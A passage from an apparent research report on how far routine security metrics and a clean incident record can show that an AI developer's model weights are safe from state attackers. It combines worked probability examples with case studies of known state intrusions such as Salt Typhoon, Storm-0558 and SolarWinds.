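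The insurance data offer some indirect evidence of this gap. A Microsoft study found that multifactor login cut the risk of compromise by 99% for individual accounts. Yet of the eleven controls Marsh compared across companies, multifactor login had the weakest link with fewer claims. Woods and Seymour suggest that some of the benefit may disappear when companies roll it out unevenly, though Marsh's simple statistics could also have produced a false result. They conclude more broadly that how a company implements a control matters more than whether it has one. For example, 98% enrolment is much less reassuring if the missing 2% includes the administrators of the weight store.

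Gaming the figures weakens protection against criminals too, but criminals tend to expose the problem. If a team has hidden unpatched machines from the statistics, a ransomware group may attack one, and the company will learn that its figure was wrong. A spy who uses the same machine has every reason to avoid detection, so the company may keep trusting the figure.

The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* criticises cybersecurity policy for relying on such proxy measures and proposes judging it by the harm that incidents cause. That would work well for frequent crimes such as ransomware. But a company could measure the harm from stolen frontier weights only after the theft had happened and someone had discovered it.

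### An example with separate routes

An invented example shows how much these other routes can matter. Suppose a criminal group has three common ways into a company: an unpatched flaw (0.10 chance of success), a phishing message (0.20) and a stolen password (0.10). The group tries all three and needs only one to work. The routes are independent, so failure on one doesn't change the chances on the others.

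The group fails only if all three routes fail, which has a probability of 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90, or 0.648, so its chance of success is about 35%. The company then improves its hygiene (basic upkeep such as patching, login protection and staff training), which cuts each route's chance of success tenfold. The probability that all three routes fail rises to 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99, or 0.960, and the group's chance of success falls to 4%.

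A state can use the same three routes and three others: a zero-day, a compromised supplier and a recruited employee. These succeed with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which better hygiene doesn't change. The probability that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.294. The improvement therefore lowers the state's overall chance of success from 1 − (0.294 × 0.648), or 81%, to 1 − (0.294 × 0.960), or 72%.

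The same work that cut the criminal's chance of getting in by 31 percentage points cut the state's by only nine. The state's reduction is exactly 0.294 times the criminal's because 0.294 is the probability that all of the state's other routes fail. If any of those routes succeeds, the state gets in however well the common routes are defended. Even perfect hygiene, which would close all three common routes, would leave the state with a 71% chance.

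The example assumes that the state tries every route, which makes hygiene look more useful against it. A cautious intelligence service might prefer a single attempt, since each failure could alert the company. It would choose its best route, the zero-day, which has a 40% chance of success both before and after the improvement. For a criminal limited to one attempt, the best chance would fall from 20% to 2%.

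The success rates for the state's other three routes are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. If each route succeeded only 5% of the time, the same hygiene would cut the state's overall chance of success from 44% to 18%. People who think good scores carry over to states can reasonably argue that the real rates are closer to 5%.

### Why hygiene may still matter against states

State attackers often use ordinary methods. Di Tizio and colleagues' *Software Updates Strategies* (2022) covers 350 campaigns by 86 advanced persistent threats, the security industry's term for skilled groups, often state-backed, that try to keep their access for a long time. The campaigns mostly used flaws that were already public. The odds of compromise were 4.9 times as high for an organisation that installed updates a month late as for one that installed them at once. The Chinese group Salt Typhoon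 also used known flaws to get into telecommunications companies, while other spies log in with stolen passwords.

Even the organisation that updated at once would still have been compromised by between 14% and 33% of the attacks aimed at it. Two of the researchers, Massacci and Di Tizio, argued in a 2023 column that rapid updating was largely ineffective and probably unnecessary for most organisations. A reply in Communications of the ACM defended updating as a high-value defence. The reply has the better case for an AI developer, because a nearly fivefold difference in odds is large and a company that may well be a target can't assume it won't be attacked.

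But the 350 campaigns are only those that somebody discovered and described, and flaws that only the attacker knows about are harder to trace. The true share of state operations that use known flaws is therefore probably lower than in the data, especially for OC5. The data also don't show whether groups that succeeded with known flaws would have given up if the victim had patched in time.

An agency running a standard OC4 operation has other targets and a limited budget for each, so good security hygiene might lead it to choose one of them instead. In an OC5 operation, it would probably try another method on the same target.

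Hygiene also makes attacks more expensive. A state that can't use a known flaw must use a better one, and a company or security firm that spots the attack may then get that flaw fixed everywhere. In principle this is a serious expense, but it may be smaller than it looks. According to Dark Reading, none of the people Ablon and her colleague interviewed believed that their flaws had come to light because a customer used them in an operation. RAND points out that states build such tools in advance and reuse them, so one more attack costs much less than developing the tool did.

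Better hygiene can also help indirectly. A security team that handles fewer criminal break-ins has more time to investigate odd events, such as an administrator's account logging in at an unusual hour. With fewer criminals inside the network, there is also less access that a state could buy from them or take over. The example above includes neither effect, since it treats the state's other routes as fixed.

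Good scores may also indicate a competent team. In one study in Woods and Seymour's review, 69% of ransomware victims with multifactor login paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multifactor login doesn't restore encrypted files, so the companies that had it probably paid less often because they were better run in general. If such companies are also better at checking suppliers and spotting recruited employees, the routes in the example are not independent, and a good patching score is modest evidence about all of them.

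Liu and colleagues' forecast contains a possible example of this. They wrote that their method wasn't aimed at highly targeted attacks with geopolitical motives, such as the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. Yet the model gave Sony a risk score of 0.90, above its 0.85 threshold for flagging an organisation. Sony's visible carelessness may have helped its attackers, or been a sign of other problems that did. This is only one case, and about a tenth of the organisations without a known incident also scored above the threshold.

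### A step that every attacker has to pass

Good scores are much more likely to carry over when the metric measures a step that no attacker can avoid. Suppose that anyone who gets into the example company must still copy the weights out of storage without the company stopping the transfer. The overall chance of theft is then the chance of getting in multiplied by the chance of getting the files out. Suppose also that the company limits how fast data can leave storage, which reduces the chance of getting the files out from 0.8 to 0.2.

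| Company's defences | Criminal's chance of theft | State's chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Neither improvement | 28% | 65% |
| Better hygiene only | 3% | 57% |
| Limit on outgoing data only | 7% | 16% |
| Both | 1% | 14% |

Hygiene is the better investment against the criminal, but the limit on outgoing data is far better against the state. The limit cuts each attacker's chance of success to a quarter, regardless of how many ways in they have. If a company regularly tested such a limit and recorded how often its testers got past it, that figure would carry over from one attacker to another.

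This depends on the step being shared. A limit on network traffic does nothing about an employee who carries the weights out of the building on hard disks. The state may also be better than a criminal at getting past the limit. If the new limit left the state with a 60% chance of getting the files out rather than 20%, its overall chance with both improvements would be 43%. Testers would have to use methods close to a state's own to learn much about how well the limit works against one.

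Some routine metrics come closer to measuring a step that many attacks share if the company narrows them. For example, strong login coverage across the whole workforce mostly measures one way in, but a company could, with little extra work, report it separately for the few accounts that can read the weights. Many outside attackers would have to get past login on those accounts, whether they arrived through a supplier or a zero-day. An attacker could still avoid that login by taking over a session afterward or breaking into the weight store's software directly.

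### Why bad scores say more than good ones

RAND's categories are cumulative, so a state is at least as likely to get in as a criminal. If bad scores show that a criminal has a 35% chance, the company knows that a state's chance is at least 35%, without estimating zero-days or spies. If good scores put the criminal's chance at 4%, the company knows only that the state's chance is 4% or more. It could be 10% or 72%, depending on routes that the scores don't measure.

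Bad scores are strong evidence that a company can't resist a state, but good scores are only weak evidence that it can. Good scores are still worth having, since basic security hygiene stops most criminals and removes a spy's easiest options. If a developer has left a critical flaw open on an internet-facing server for 60 days, its security team can tell the board that a foreign intelligence service may be able to exploit it. Even if the team fixes every such flaw within two days, it still has to examine suppliers, staff and the systems that store the model's weights before it can tell the board much about whether the company could resist a state.

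## What would the metrics have shown during known state intrusions?

Routine metrics would have shown the weaknesses used in some known state intrusions but not in others. Some intruders used flaws that the victim had left unfixed for months or years, which patching metrics can reveal. Others came in through a trusted supplier, a stolen key or a device that nobody monitored, and the victim's metrics could look excellent until the intrusion was discovered.

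### What Mandiant's figures cover

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the targeted attacks the firm investigated in 2025, up from 11 days in 2024. The median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs under false or stolen identities to earn money for their government.

The 14-day figure mostly reflects criminal intrusions, and part of it has nothing to do with the victims' defences. In 14% of all cases, and 44% of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker, typically through a ransom note. Mandiant gives a median dwell time of seven days for intrusions that attackers announced, nine days for those that victims discovered themselves, and about 25 days for those reported by police, security firms or other outsiders.

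The mix of attackers can also move the median, which fell from 416 days in 2011 to 14 in 2025. Mandiant (2024) has acknowledged that ransomware helps bring it down. Suppose an investigator handles ten spies in one year, each of whom stayed for 400 days. The next year, the investigator handles ten more such spies, plus 30 ransomware gangs that announced themselves after a week. The median falls from 400 days to seven, although detection of spies has not improved.

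Mandiant's clients found 52% of the 2025 intrusions themselves, up from 43% a year earlier. This is progress, but the figure combines every kind of attacker and counts only intrusions that somebody found, so undetected spying would not lower it.

Missing records probably make even the 122-day figure too low. Investigators can date an intrusion only from the earliest evidence they find, and many organisations keep their logs for just 90 days. If a spy has been inside for two years, the oldest surviving trace may be much more recent than the break-in. Some intruders also destroy evidence. Mandiant describes a suspected state group that deleted login records, altered file dates, ran its malware only in memory and stayed hidden for several years.

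A company with a good dwell time may still discover intruders too late. In 2024, Mandiant's testers needed an average of five to seven days to achieve their objectives inside a client's network. Victims who discovered intruders themselves took a median of nine days, by which time the intruders could easily have taken what they wanted.

Mandiant estimates that attackers first use a flaw about a week before the fix, but this estimate has a similar limit because it can include only flaws whose use somebody noticed. Even so, the mean shifted sharply, from 63 days after the fix in 2018 to one day before it by 2024.

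Fast patching remains useful even when some attackers exploit a flaw before a fix is available. At least four groups had probably used a flaw in SAP's NetWeaver business software by the time SAP released a fix in April 2025, and Google's analysts then saw six more groups use it. At least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the fix, and three more did so after. A company that installed both fixes on the first day would have stopped nine groups from using these flaws, including several suspected Chinese espionage groups, but one of the other six could already have broken in.

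### Known flaws in routers and firewalls

Patch delay would have warned most clearly of intrusions by two Chinese state groups, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Volt Typhoon breaks into American power, water, transport and communications organisations, apparently so that China can disrupt them in a crisis. Microsoft described the group publicly in May 2023. In February 2024, CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI reported that the group had kept access to some victims' systems for at least five years.

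Volt Typhoon commonly gets in through known flaws or zero-days in internet-facing routers, firewalls and VPN gateways (the machines that let staff connect from outside). In one confirmed case, the agencies thought the group probably got in through a known, unpatched flaw in the victim's firewall. Once inside, the group relies on stolen passwords and the victim's own administrative tools, so a security tool that looks for malware has little to find. The victim's count of handled alerts could stay normal.

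Salt Typhoon spies on telecommunications networks. According to Mandiant, which tracks it under another name, the group has probably been active since 2020 and has stayed in some networks for years. It breaks into an exposed router or VPN gateway and turns on the device's built-in traffic recording. It extracts unencrypted passwords from the recordings and uses them to reach other devices that carry more valuable traffic. It moves the data it collects to the edge of the network, where there is less monitoring, and sends it out.

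None of this requires a zero-day. In an August 2025 advisory, US and allied agencies wrote that the group had had considerable success with publicly known flaws and that they had not seen it use a zero-day. One flaw they listed dated from 2018. CISA's director said in January 2025 that her staff had first noticed the group on federal government networks, before anyone connected it with the telecommunications break-ins.

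A router with an unpatched flaw from 2018 should produce a terrible patching figure, but only if the figure includes the router. Mandiant notes that companies often leave network devices out of their asset inventories and vulnerability checks. Even when these devices are counted, an average can hide them. If a company patches 10,000 laptops after three days and has left 20 routers unpatched for 1,000 days, its mean delay is about five days and its median is three, which most boards would consider good.

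The two groups are therefore good evidence that basic upkeep matters against state attackers, but weaker evidence that a company-wide patching figure would have revealed the risk. The dangerous machines are few and often missing from such figures.

### An old signing key at Microsoft

In May and June 2023, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email from 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts.

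The intruders had one of Microsoft's signing keys. When a user logs in, Microsoft uses a key like this to sign a token, a digital pass that lets the user into a mailbox without logging in again. Anyone who has the key can forge tokens for other people's accounts. Tokens signed with this key should have worked only for consumer email, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let them open government and business mailboxes too. The forged tokens would have worked even if the State Department had had strong login on every account.

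Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. The company replaced consumer keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys. The intruders used this key more than two years after its planned retirement.

None of the six common metrics includes the age of signing keys. Measuring it would have taken little effort and would have shown a problem for two years. The Board concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing keys by hand, finished automating the process or set up alerts for old ones. Although the attacker was a capable state group, the failure was basic, and other cloud providers already had controls that Microsoft lacked.

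Microsoft couldn't determine how the group got the key. In September 2023, it published a blog post saying the key had most probably leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when the system fails. Microsoft soon realised it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, and told the Board in November that the post was inaccurate. It didn't correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

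As of March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when Storm-0558 had obtained the key. It had examined 46 hypotheses, including a malicious insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. Its leading theory was that mistakes had let the key leave its secure environment, and that Storm-0558 had then reached it through an engineer's account. The group had entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 using the compromised laptop of an engineer whose company Microsoft had acquired, but the Cyber Safety Review Board found no direct evidence connecting that intrusion with the key.

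This uncertainty makes the dwell time almost meaningless. The first known access to a mailbox was on 15 May 2023 and the State Department noticed something odd on 15 June, so the dwell time could be one month. But Microsoft's logs went back only 30 days by default, and the access may have begun earlier. If the group took the key during the 2021 intrusion, the theft stayed hidden for about two years. The key theft is the closer parallel to stealing model weights, because a thief can copy either one and leave the original working.

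The State Department found the intrusion because it had paid for a premium Microsoft licence that included a log of every access to its mailboxes. Its security team had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that used the log to flag programs reading mail in unusual ways. The alert went off on 16 June. It had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the team investigated and called Microsoft the same day.

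A quarterly count of alerts handled would have recorded this as one more alert, and a team whose manager wanted a shorter queue might well have dismissed it. The log mattered more than the count. CISA later recreated how the group had taken the emails and concluded that the intruders could not have read the mail without leaving entries in the log, however well they forged the tokens. But few if any of the other victims had bought that log.

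When Microsoft disabled the key on 24 June, the state group almost immediately turned to phishing, one of the most ordinary methods there is, to get back into the same mailboxes. The victims' resistance to phishing, which had been irrelevant a day earlier, now mattered a great deal.

### The CIA's stolen hacking tools

The most direct official statement about unnoticed theft comes from the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017). The report concluded that an employee stole a large collection of the agency's hacking tools in spring 2016. The CIA found out on 7 March 2017, when WikiLeaks announced that it had the collection, which it called Vault 7.

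The task force wrote that if the employee had stolen the data for a state adversary and nobody had published it, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It added that the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems, the computers its operational units ran for themselves. The document became public through a court case about the stolen tools. Senator Wyden's office explained in *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report* that the senator obtained a redacted excerpt from the Department of Justice after lawyers used it as evidence.

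The remark is about something that did not happen, and "might" allows that the agency could have found out later by other means. It is still strong evidence, because the task force had access to the agency's records and no reason to exaggerate the failure. The attacker was an employee, who would rank as OC3 on RAND's scale, and not a foreign service breaking in from outside. That makes the lesson worse for a company worried about OC5, because one of the world's leading intelligence agencies missed a much weaker attacker for about a year.

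The network was certified and accredited, and it complied with every agency requirement at the time, so a compliance indicator would have been green. Yet users shared administrator passwords, nothing effective stopped them from copying files to removable drives, and old data stayed available to them indefinitely. The network also lacked monitoring of user activity, so its incident count would have stayed at zero for the year between the theft and the announcement.

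Patch delay and phishing tests don't measure the risk from an employee who already has access. A metric for strong login might have exposed the shared passwords, but only if it covered administrators on this network. The share of sensitive systems with monitoring would have been more useful. The CIA already monitored its main office network but had been slow to extend monitoring to the systems that held its cyber weapons.

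Without logs, the CIA could only estimate that it had lost between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data. It judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have a valuable folder containing the finished versions of the tools. That folder was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to copy out. Frontier model weights are about as large, so this supports limits on outgoing data, but only modestly, because the agency also couldn't rule out that the employee had taken far more than several terabytes.

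### A supplier's update and unmonitored devices

In the SolarWinds operation, the prompt updating that earns a good patching score exposed organisations to the attack. SolarWinds makes Orion, software that many organisations use to manage their networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service had broken into the company by September 2019 and then hid a backdoor, a secret way in, inside official Orion updates. From March 2020, SolarWinds signed these updates and sent them to its customers as usual. About 18,000 customers received one, and the intruders used the access to go further into roughly 100 companies and nine US federal agencies.

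A customer who installed the update on the first day let the intruders in sooner than one who took three months, yet the installation counted as a success in its patching figure. It would still be foolish to patch slowly, because many attackers use known flaws and few can carry out an operation like this. None of a customer's six metrics would have given warning, because the weakness was in the supplier's systems for building software, which the customer didn't measure and usually couldn't inspect.

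The security firm FireEye, which owned Mandiant at the time, discovered the operation in December 2020. Its staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone for logging in to an employee's account. They then found that intruders had stolen the hacking tools FireEye used to test its clients, and they traced the break-in to Orion. A routine login control had led to the discovery of a top Russian service's operation about nine months after the first infected updates went out. FireEye's experience in investigating break-ins helped. Most of the other victims learned of their own break-ins only after FireEye's announcement.

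SolarWinds also looks the most like an operation at OC5, RAND's highest category. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, estimated in 2021 that more than 1,000 engineers had worked on it. That would match OC5 staffing, but nobody outside the Russian service can check the number.

Suspected Chinese espionage groups install the BRICKSTORM backdoor on network appliances and on the servers that run virtual machines. These devices are hard to monitor because they usually can't run the security software that watches laptops and ordinary servers. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruders stayed hidden for an average of 393 days. The victims included law firms, technology companies and providers of online software, so the campaign is more relevant to AI developers than one against power stations.

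In at least two cases, the intruders used a management server to copy whole virtual machines, including ones that held the organisation's passwords. They read the copies' disks without switching the copies on, so the security software installed on them never ran. In several other cases, they logged in to internal code stores with valid credentials and downloaded the contents. This can resemble an engineer's normal work, so it may not trigger an alert. Throughout such a theft, a company could truthfully report that all its servers have security software and that it handles every alert within an hour.

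It is hard to say whether faster patching would have helped. The intruders used a zero-day in at least one case, but investigators often couldn't establish how they got in because the logs had expired. Mandiant points out that even 360 days of logs would not cover the average intrusion in the campaign. A company can easily report how many days it keeps logs from its network devices. From a figure of 90 days, these victims could have seen, before any break-in, that they would be unable to reconstruct a long one.

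Some victims found BRICKSTORM by scanning their backups. In several cases, the intruders had already removed it from the live systems, so a search of those systems alone would have missed it.

A closed incident may not be over, either. Yoder and colleagues describe intruders who installed a new copy of the backdoor on an internal server after the victim had begun its investigation, and set it not to contact them until a date months later. The Hacker News (2026) reported another BRICKSTORM case in June 2026, in which the first compromise was at least 18 months earlier. After the victim cleaned its systems, the intruders returned with stolen administrator credentials and connected to its firewall.

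Investigators then discovered that the same group had compromised the firm that managed the victim's IT. A version of BRICKSTORM had been on that firm's firewall since about the time of the break-in at the victim. The victim's incident log could have shown one resolved intrusion while the intruders were still inside its supplier.

### The six cases compared

The times in the table are mostly minimums, because several victims had lost the records from the start of the intrusion.

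| Case | Way in | Time hidden | Who found it | Routine metric that could have given warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon | Known flaws and zero-days in network devices | At least five years at some victims | Microsoft and US agencies | Patch delay, if it covered network devices |
| Salt Typhoon | Known flaws in network devices | Years at some victims | CISA, on federal networks | Patch delay, if it covered network devices |
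| Storm-0558 | Stolen signing key and a flaw in Microsoft's checks | About a month for the mailboxes; unknown for the key | The State Department, through its own alert | None of the six; the age of the key would have |
| Vault 7 | Employee with access | About a year | WikiLeaks, by announcing it | None of the six, unless login figures covered the network |
| SolarWinds | Backdoor in a supplier's update | About nine months from the first infected updates | FireEye, after a login alert | None; fast patching let the intruders in sooner |
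| BRICKSTORM | Often unknown; a zero-day in at least one case | 393 days on average | Mandiant and victims, some by scanning backups | Usually none; short log retention would have shown that a long intrusion could not be traced |

Patch delay might have given warning in two of the six cases, but we can't estimate from this how often it works against states, because these are famous cases that somebody discovered. Most of the discoveries depended on something a luckier or more careful attacker could have avoided. Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that Storm-0558 had used more sophisticated hidden networks in the past. An earlier disruption had apparently forced the group onto servers that were easier to identify. If this group was easier to trace than usual, other state operations are probably harder to find than the table suggests.

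The sample also leaves out attacks that failed. If a state service found every known flaw fixed at one company and chose another victim, there would be no investigation to study. The six cases may therefore make basic security look less useful against states than it is.

An operation against many victims is also easier to discover than an operation against one. Storm-0558 entered 22 organisations, and an alarm at one of them led to the others learning of the operation. If each victim had an independent 5% chance of noticing, there would be a 68% chance that at least one of the 22 noticed. A state that wanted one developer's weights might need to enter only that developer's network, and under the same assumption its chance of being discovered would be 5%.

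## Is the absence of known incidents evidence of safety?

A clean incident record is some evidence that nobody has stolen a company's model weights. It is strong evidence if the company would almost certainly have noticed a theft, but weak evidence if the theft would probably have stayed hidden, as several known state intrusions did for years.

### Four explanations for a clean record

The public could know of no theft for four reasons: nobody has tried to steal the weights, attackers have tried and failed, a thief has succeeded without the company noticing, or the company knows of a theft and has kept quiet.

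AI developers very likely face some attacks. Axios' *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026) describes AI companies as prime targets for supply chain attacks, in which attackers tamper with software that many companies use. But these attackers may want passwords or money, so their activity is only weak evidence that a state has tried to steal model weights.

The clean record is evidence about the company's defences only if someone has tried to get past them. Failed attacks are some evidence that the defences work, but the attackers may have learned from their failures. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of an attacker who guesses passwords from a finite list and never repeats a guess. With 1,000 possible passwords, the first guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. After 900 failures, the next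 guess has a 1 in 100 chance. The company still has a clean record, but the attacker is much closer to getting in and could sell the list of wrong guesses.

The fourth explanation mainly concerns outsiders, because companies don't always disclose what they know promptly or in full. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* (James, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI was slow to tell Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, about its models' role in a July break-in there. The ten days may include time OpenAI needed to work out what had happened. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic completely redacted one incident from its August risk report. A Claude model that reviewed the draft objected that the company could have published an abstracted version. Neither case involved stolen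 weights, but both show that a company's private record can differ from its public one.

### How silence changes an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a clean record should reassure a company. Let p be the chance of a theft before anyone looks at the record. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that the company would have learned of a successful theft by the time it judges the record. Assume also that the company never wrongly concludes that someone has stolen its weights.

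The record can then be silent in two ways. Either a theft happened and stayed hidden, which has probability p(1 − d), or no theft happened, which has probability 1 − p. The chance of a theft given silence is the first probability divided by the sum of the two:

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose the prior chance of a theft, p, is 20%. The absence of a known theft lowers that chance to 2.4% if the company would know of 90% of thefts, but only to 18.4% if it would know of 10%.

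People who disagree a great deal about p, the prior probability of a theft, can still agree on how much the absence of known incidents should change their estimates. Whatever the odds of a theft were before, it multiplies them by 1 − d, where d is the probability that a theft would have become known. If d is 0.9, odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 40.

The 20% could come from a 50% chance that someone has tried and a 40% chance that an attempt succeeds. Before anyone looks at the record, the chances are 50% for no attempt, 30% for failed attempts and 20% for a theft. If the record shows no thefts, they become 61%, 37% and 2% with d at 0.9, or 51%, 31% and 18% with d at 0.1. In both cases, no attempt is still five-thirds as likely as failed attempts, so even a company that is very good at noticing thefts can't tell from the lack of them whether its defences work or nobody has tested them.

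An average value of d can also hide a large difference between attackers. Suppose a company faces a 10% chance of theft by criminals, which it would notice 90% of the time, and a 10% chance of theft by a state, which it would notice 10% of the time. For simplicity, assume at most one of these thefts happens. If the company notices no theft, the chance that criminals stole from it falls from 10% to about 1%, but the chance that a state did remains exactly 10%.

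The second result arises because the company had a 90% chance of a silent record overall, and would have had the same chance if a state had stolen the weights. A silent record is therefore no evidence for or against theft by a state. The total chance of a theft still falls from 20% to 11%, and a board that sees only the total may conclude that the risk from every attacker has nearly halved.

Outsiders also have to allow for thefts that a company notices but doesn't disclose. If a company would notice half of all thefts and announce 40% of those it noticed, an outsider would hear of only 20% of thefts. If both started with a 20% estimate that a theft had occurred, the company would lower its estimate to 11% after noticing none, while the outsider would lower theirs only to 17% after hearing of none.

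### How many thefts a silent record allows

A company may also want to know how often thefts could be happening without its knowledge. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule for a similar problem. If none of n patients has had a particular complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n, as long as n is above 30. After 100 operations without the complication, a surgeon can therefore rule out a rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

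The same reasoning applies to thefts. Suppose thefts happen independently at an average rate of r per year and the company learns of a fraction d of them. Over T years, the expected number of known thefts is rdT, and the chance that there are none is e^(−rdT). This chance falls to 5% when rdT is about 3, so if the company knows of no thefts over that period, the upper limit on the yearly rate is about 3/(dT), with 95% confidence.

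| Detection probability | Chance of a theft after silence, starting from 20% | Upper limit on thefts per year after five silent years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 2.4% | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 11.1% | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 18.4% | 6 |
| 0 | 20% | None |

The upper limit means only that, at d = 0.1, even six thefts a year would leave a 5% chance of five years without a known theft. It isn't an estimate of the true rate. Top-priority state operations are rare, and it is implausible that a developer loses its weights six times a year. But the record can't rule out much lower rates either, so any confidence that thefts are rare has to come from other evidence.

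A company also can't tell from silence alone whether thefts are rare or just rarely detected, because the formula contains only the product of the theft rate and the detection probability. The chance of five silent years is 61% if thefts average one every ten years and all are detected, and it is the same if they average one a year and each has a 10% chance of being detected. The theft rate is ten times higher in the second case, but the company's incident log would probably look the same in both, and a longer log wouldn't help it tell them apart.

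Medical researchers therefore consider how thoroughly a study's investigators looked for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking two questions about any study that reports no harmful events: how thorough were the methods for detecting them, and how many patients were studied and for how long? These questions correspond to d and T respectively. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that regulatory guidance advises against calculating the frequency of side effects from spontaneous reports, which depend on somebody noticing a problem and choosing to report it. Most companies' incident logs are more like spontaneous reports than clinical trial data.

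The T in the formula should include only the years in which the company had weights that a state would want. Anthropic concluded in April 2026 that its Mythos model had made it a target for well-resourced attackers, so its years without a known incident before then are much weaker evidence about how it would fare now.

### Thefts that come to light late

The detection probability also depends on how long ago a theft took place. Suppose every theft is eventually discovered and the time to discovery follows an exponential distribution, so a hidden theft has the same chance of being discovered each day, however long it has stayed hidden. If the mean is 390 days, roughly the average time attackers stayed in victims' networks in the BRICKSTORM campaign, the chance that the company knows about an intrusion after t days is 1 − e^(−t/390). For an intrusion that began 180 days ago, the chance is only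 37%.

If the company thought there was a 20% chance of a theft on that day, 180 days without any sign of one would lower its estimate to 13.6%. After two years the estimate would be 3.7%, even if the company had done nothing but wait.

The delay matters most for new models, because there has been less time to discover a theft. These are also often the models thieves most want. If a company finished training a model 180 days ago and thefts were equally likely on each day since, it would now know of only about 20% of them. For thefts spread evenly over the past five years, it would know of 79%.

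Both percentages are probably too high, because the average of about 390 days comes only from discovered intrusions. If half of all thefts were never discovered, the figures would be 10% and 39%. Discovery may also become less likely as old logs expire, which would make waiting less useful than the exponential formula implies.

### What a failure-free period proves

Even a company that noticed every theft immediately would learn little about the risk of rare thefts from a few years without any. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, studied this problem for software whose failure could kill people. They asked whether testing could show that a system met requirements such as one for civil airliners, which allowed fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation.

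If a system has run for t₀ hours without failure, an observer who started with no opinion about how often it fails should assign a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to its running for at least another t hours without failure. The probability that it will run for at least as long again is therefore one half. To have even odds of a billion more hours without failure, the observer must first have seen a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

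If the same formula held for thefts, a company with five clean years would have a 50% chance of five more and an 83% chance of one more. It would need 99 clean years to be 99% confident that the next year would also be clean.

This assumes that the company notices every theft. If it would notice only one in ten, five years without a known theft are only as much evidence as half a year with perfect detection. The chance of getting through the next year without a theft, seen or unseen, then falls from 83% to 33%. That forecast is too low for most companies, which have other reasons to expect few thefts, but it shows how little evidence the record provides.

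If an observer starts with a stronger belief, most of the final confidence comes from that belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a system needs a median time to failure of a million hours but gets only a thousand hours of testing. The observer essentially has to believe before the test begins that the system meets the requirement. Similarly, if d was 0.1, a board that is 99% sure after a silent period that nobody has stolen the weights must have been 98.9% sure beforehand. It would need a good reason for that earlier confidence, such as the design of the company's weight store.

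In a 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini found that their basic message still held. Faster and cheaper computers had made much longer tests feasible, but this made other doubts more important, including whether testers could trust the test oracle, the means of recognising a failure. A company that wants to know about past thefts is worse off than a software tester, because it can't rerun the past with better monitoring.

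### Attackers who choose their moment

The comparison between software failures and thefts has limits because thieves plan. Littlewood and colleagues examined these limits when they tried to apply reliability research methods to security. They pointed out that a system can run indefinitely without a breach if nobody attacks it, so operating time is a poor measure of how severely attackers have tested it. They proposed measuring the attackers' effort instead, including their money, time, experience and ability.

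Suppose criminals have spent 50 person-years attacking a developer without success. An OC5 operation might spend 3,000. If we use effort instead of time in the formula, it gives the developer only a 1.6% chance of withstanding the operation. This estimate is crude because the formula assumes we know nothing else about the defences and treats a state's person-year as equal to a criminal's. Even so, 50 person-years of failed attacks are a small test compared with what a state could do.

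Attackers also abandon methods that have failed and invent new ones, so the mix of attacks never settles down as the ordinary use of a program can. Littlewood and colleagues didn't think this ruled out using probability, since a new attack and a freak combination of ordinary inputs may both surprise a system's owner.

The difference matters a great deal for a state attacker, however, because a spy, unlike a freak input, can wait until monitoring is weak. Suppose a company would notice half of all thefts on average but only 5% of those through one of its suppliers. If a state finds this out and goes through the supplier, the relevant detection probability is 5%. Detecting no theft then lowers a 20% estimate that one has occurred to 19.2%, whereas using the company's average would lower it to 11.1%.

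Littlewood and Strigini's warning is even more relevant to an adaptive attacker than to faulty software. However, their formula is less reliable for forecasting attacks, because a state can suddenly change its priorities.

### Herley's argument about security claims

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, also argues that a breach can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because a breach may still come. So no period without a breach can refute the claim that a system is insecure.

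Herley used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This doesn't prove that the password was secure or refute the claim that such a password is insecure, since an attack might not have happened yet.

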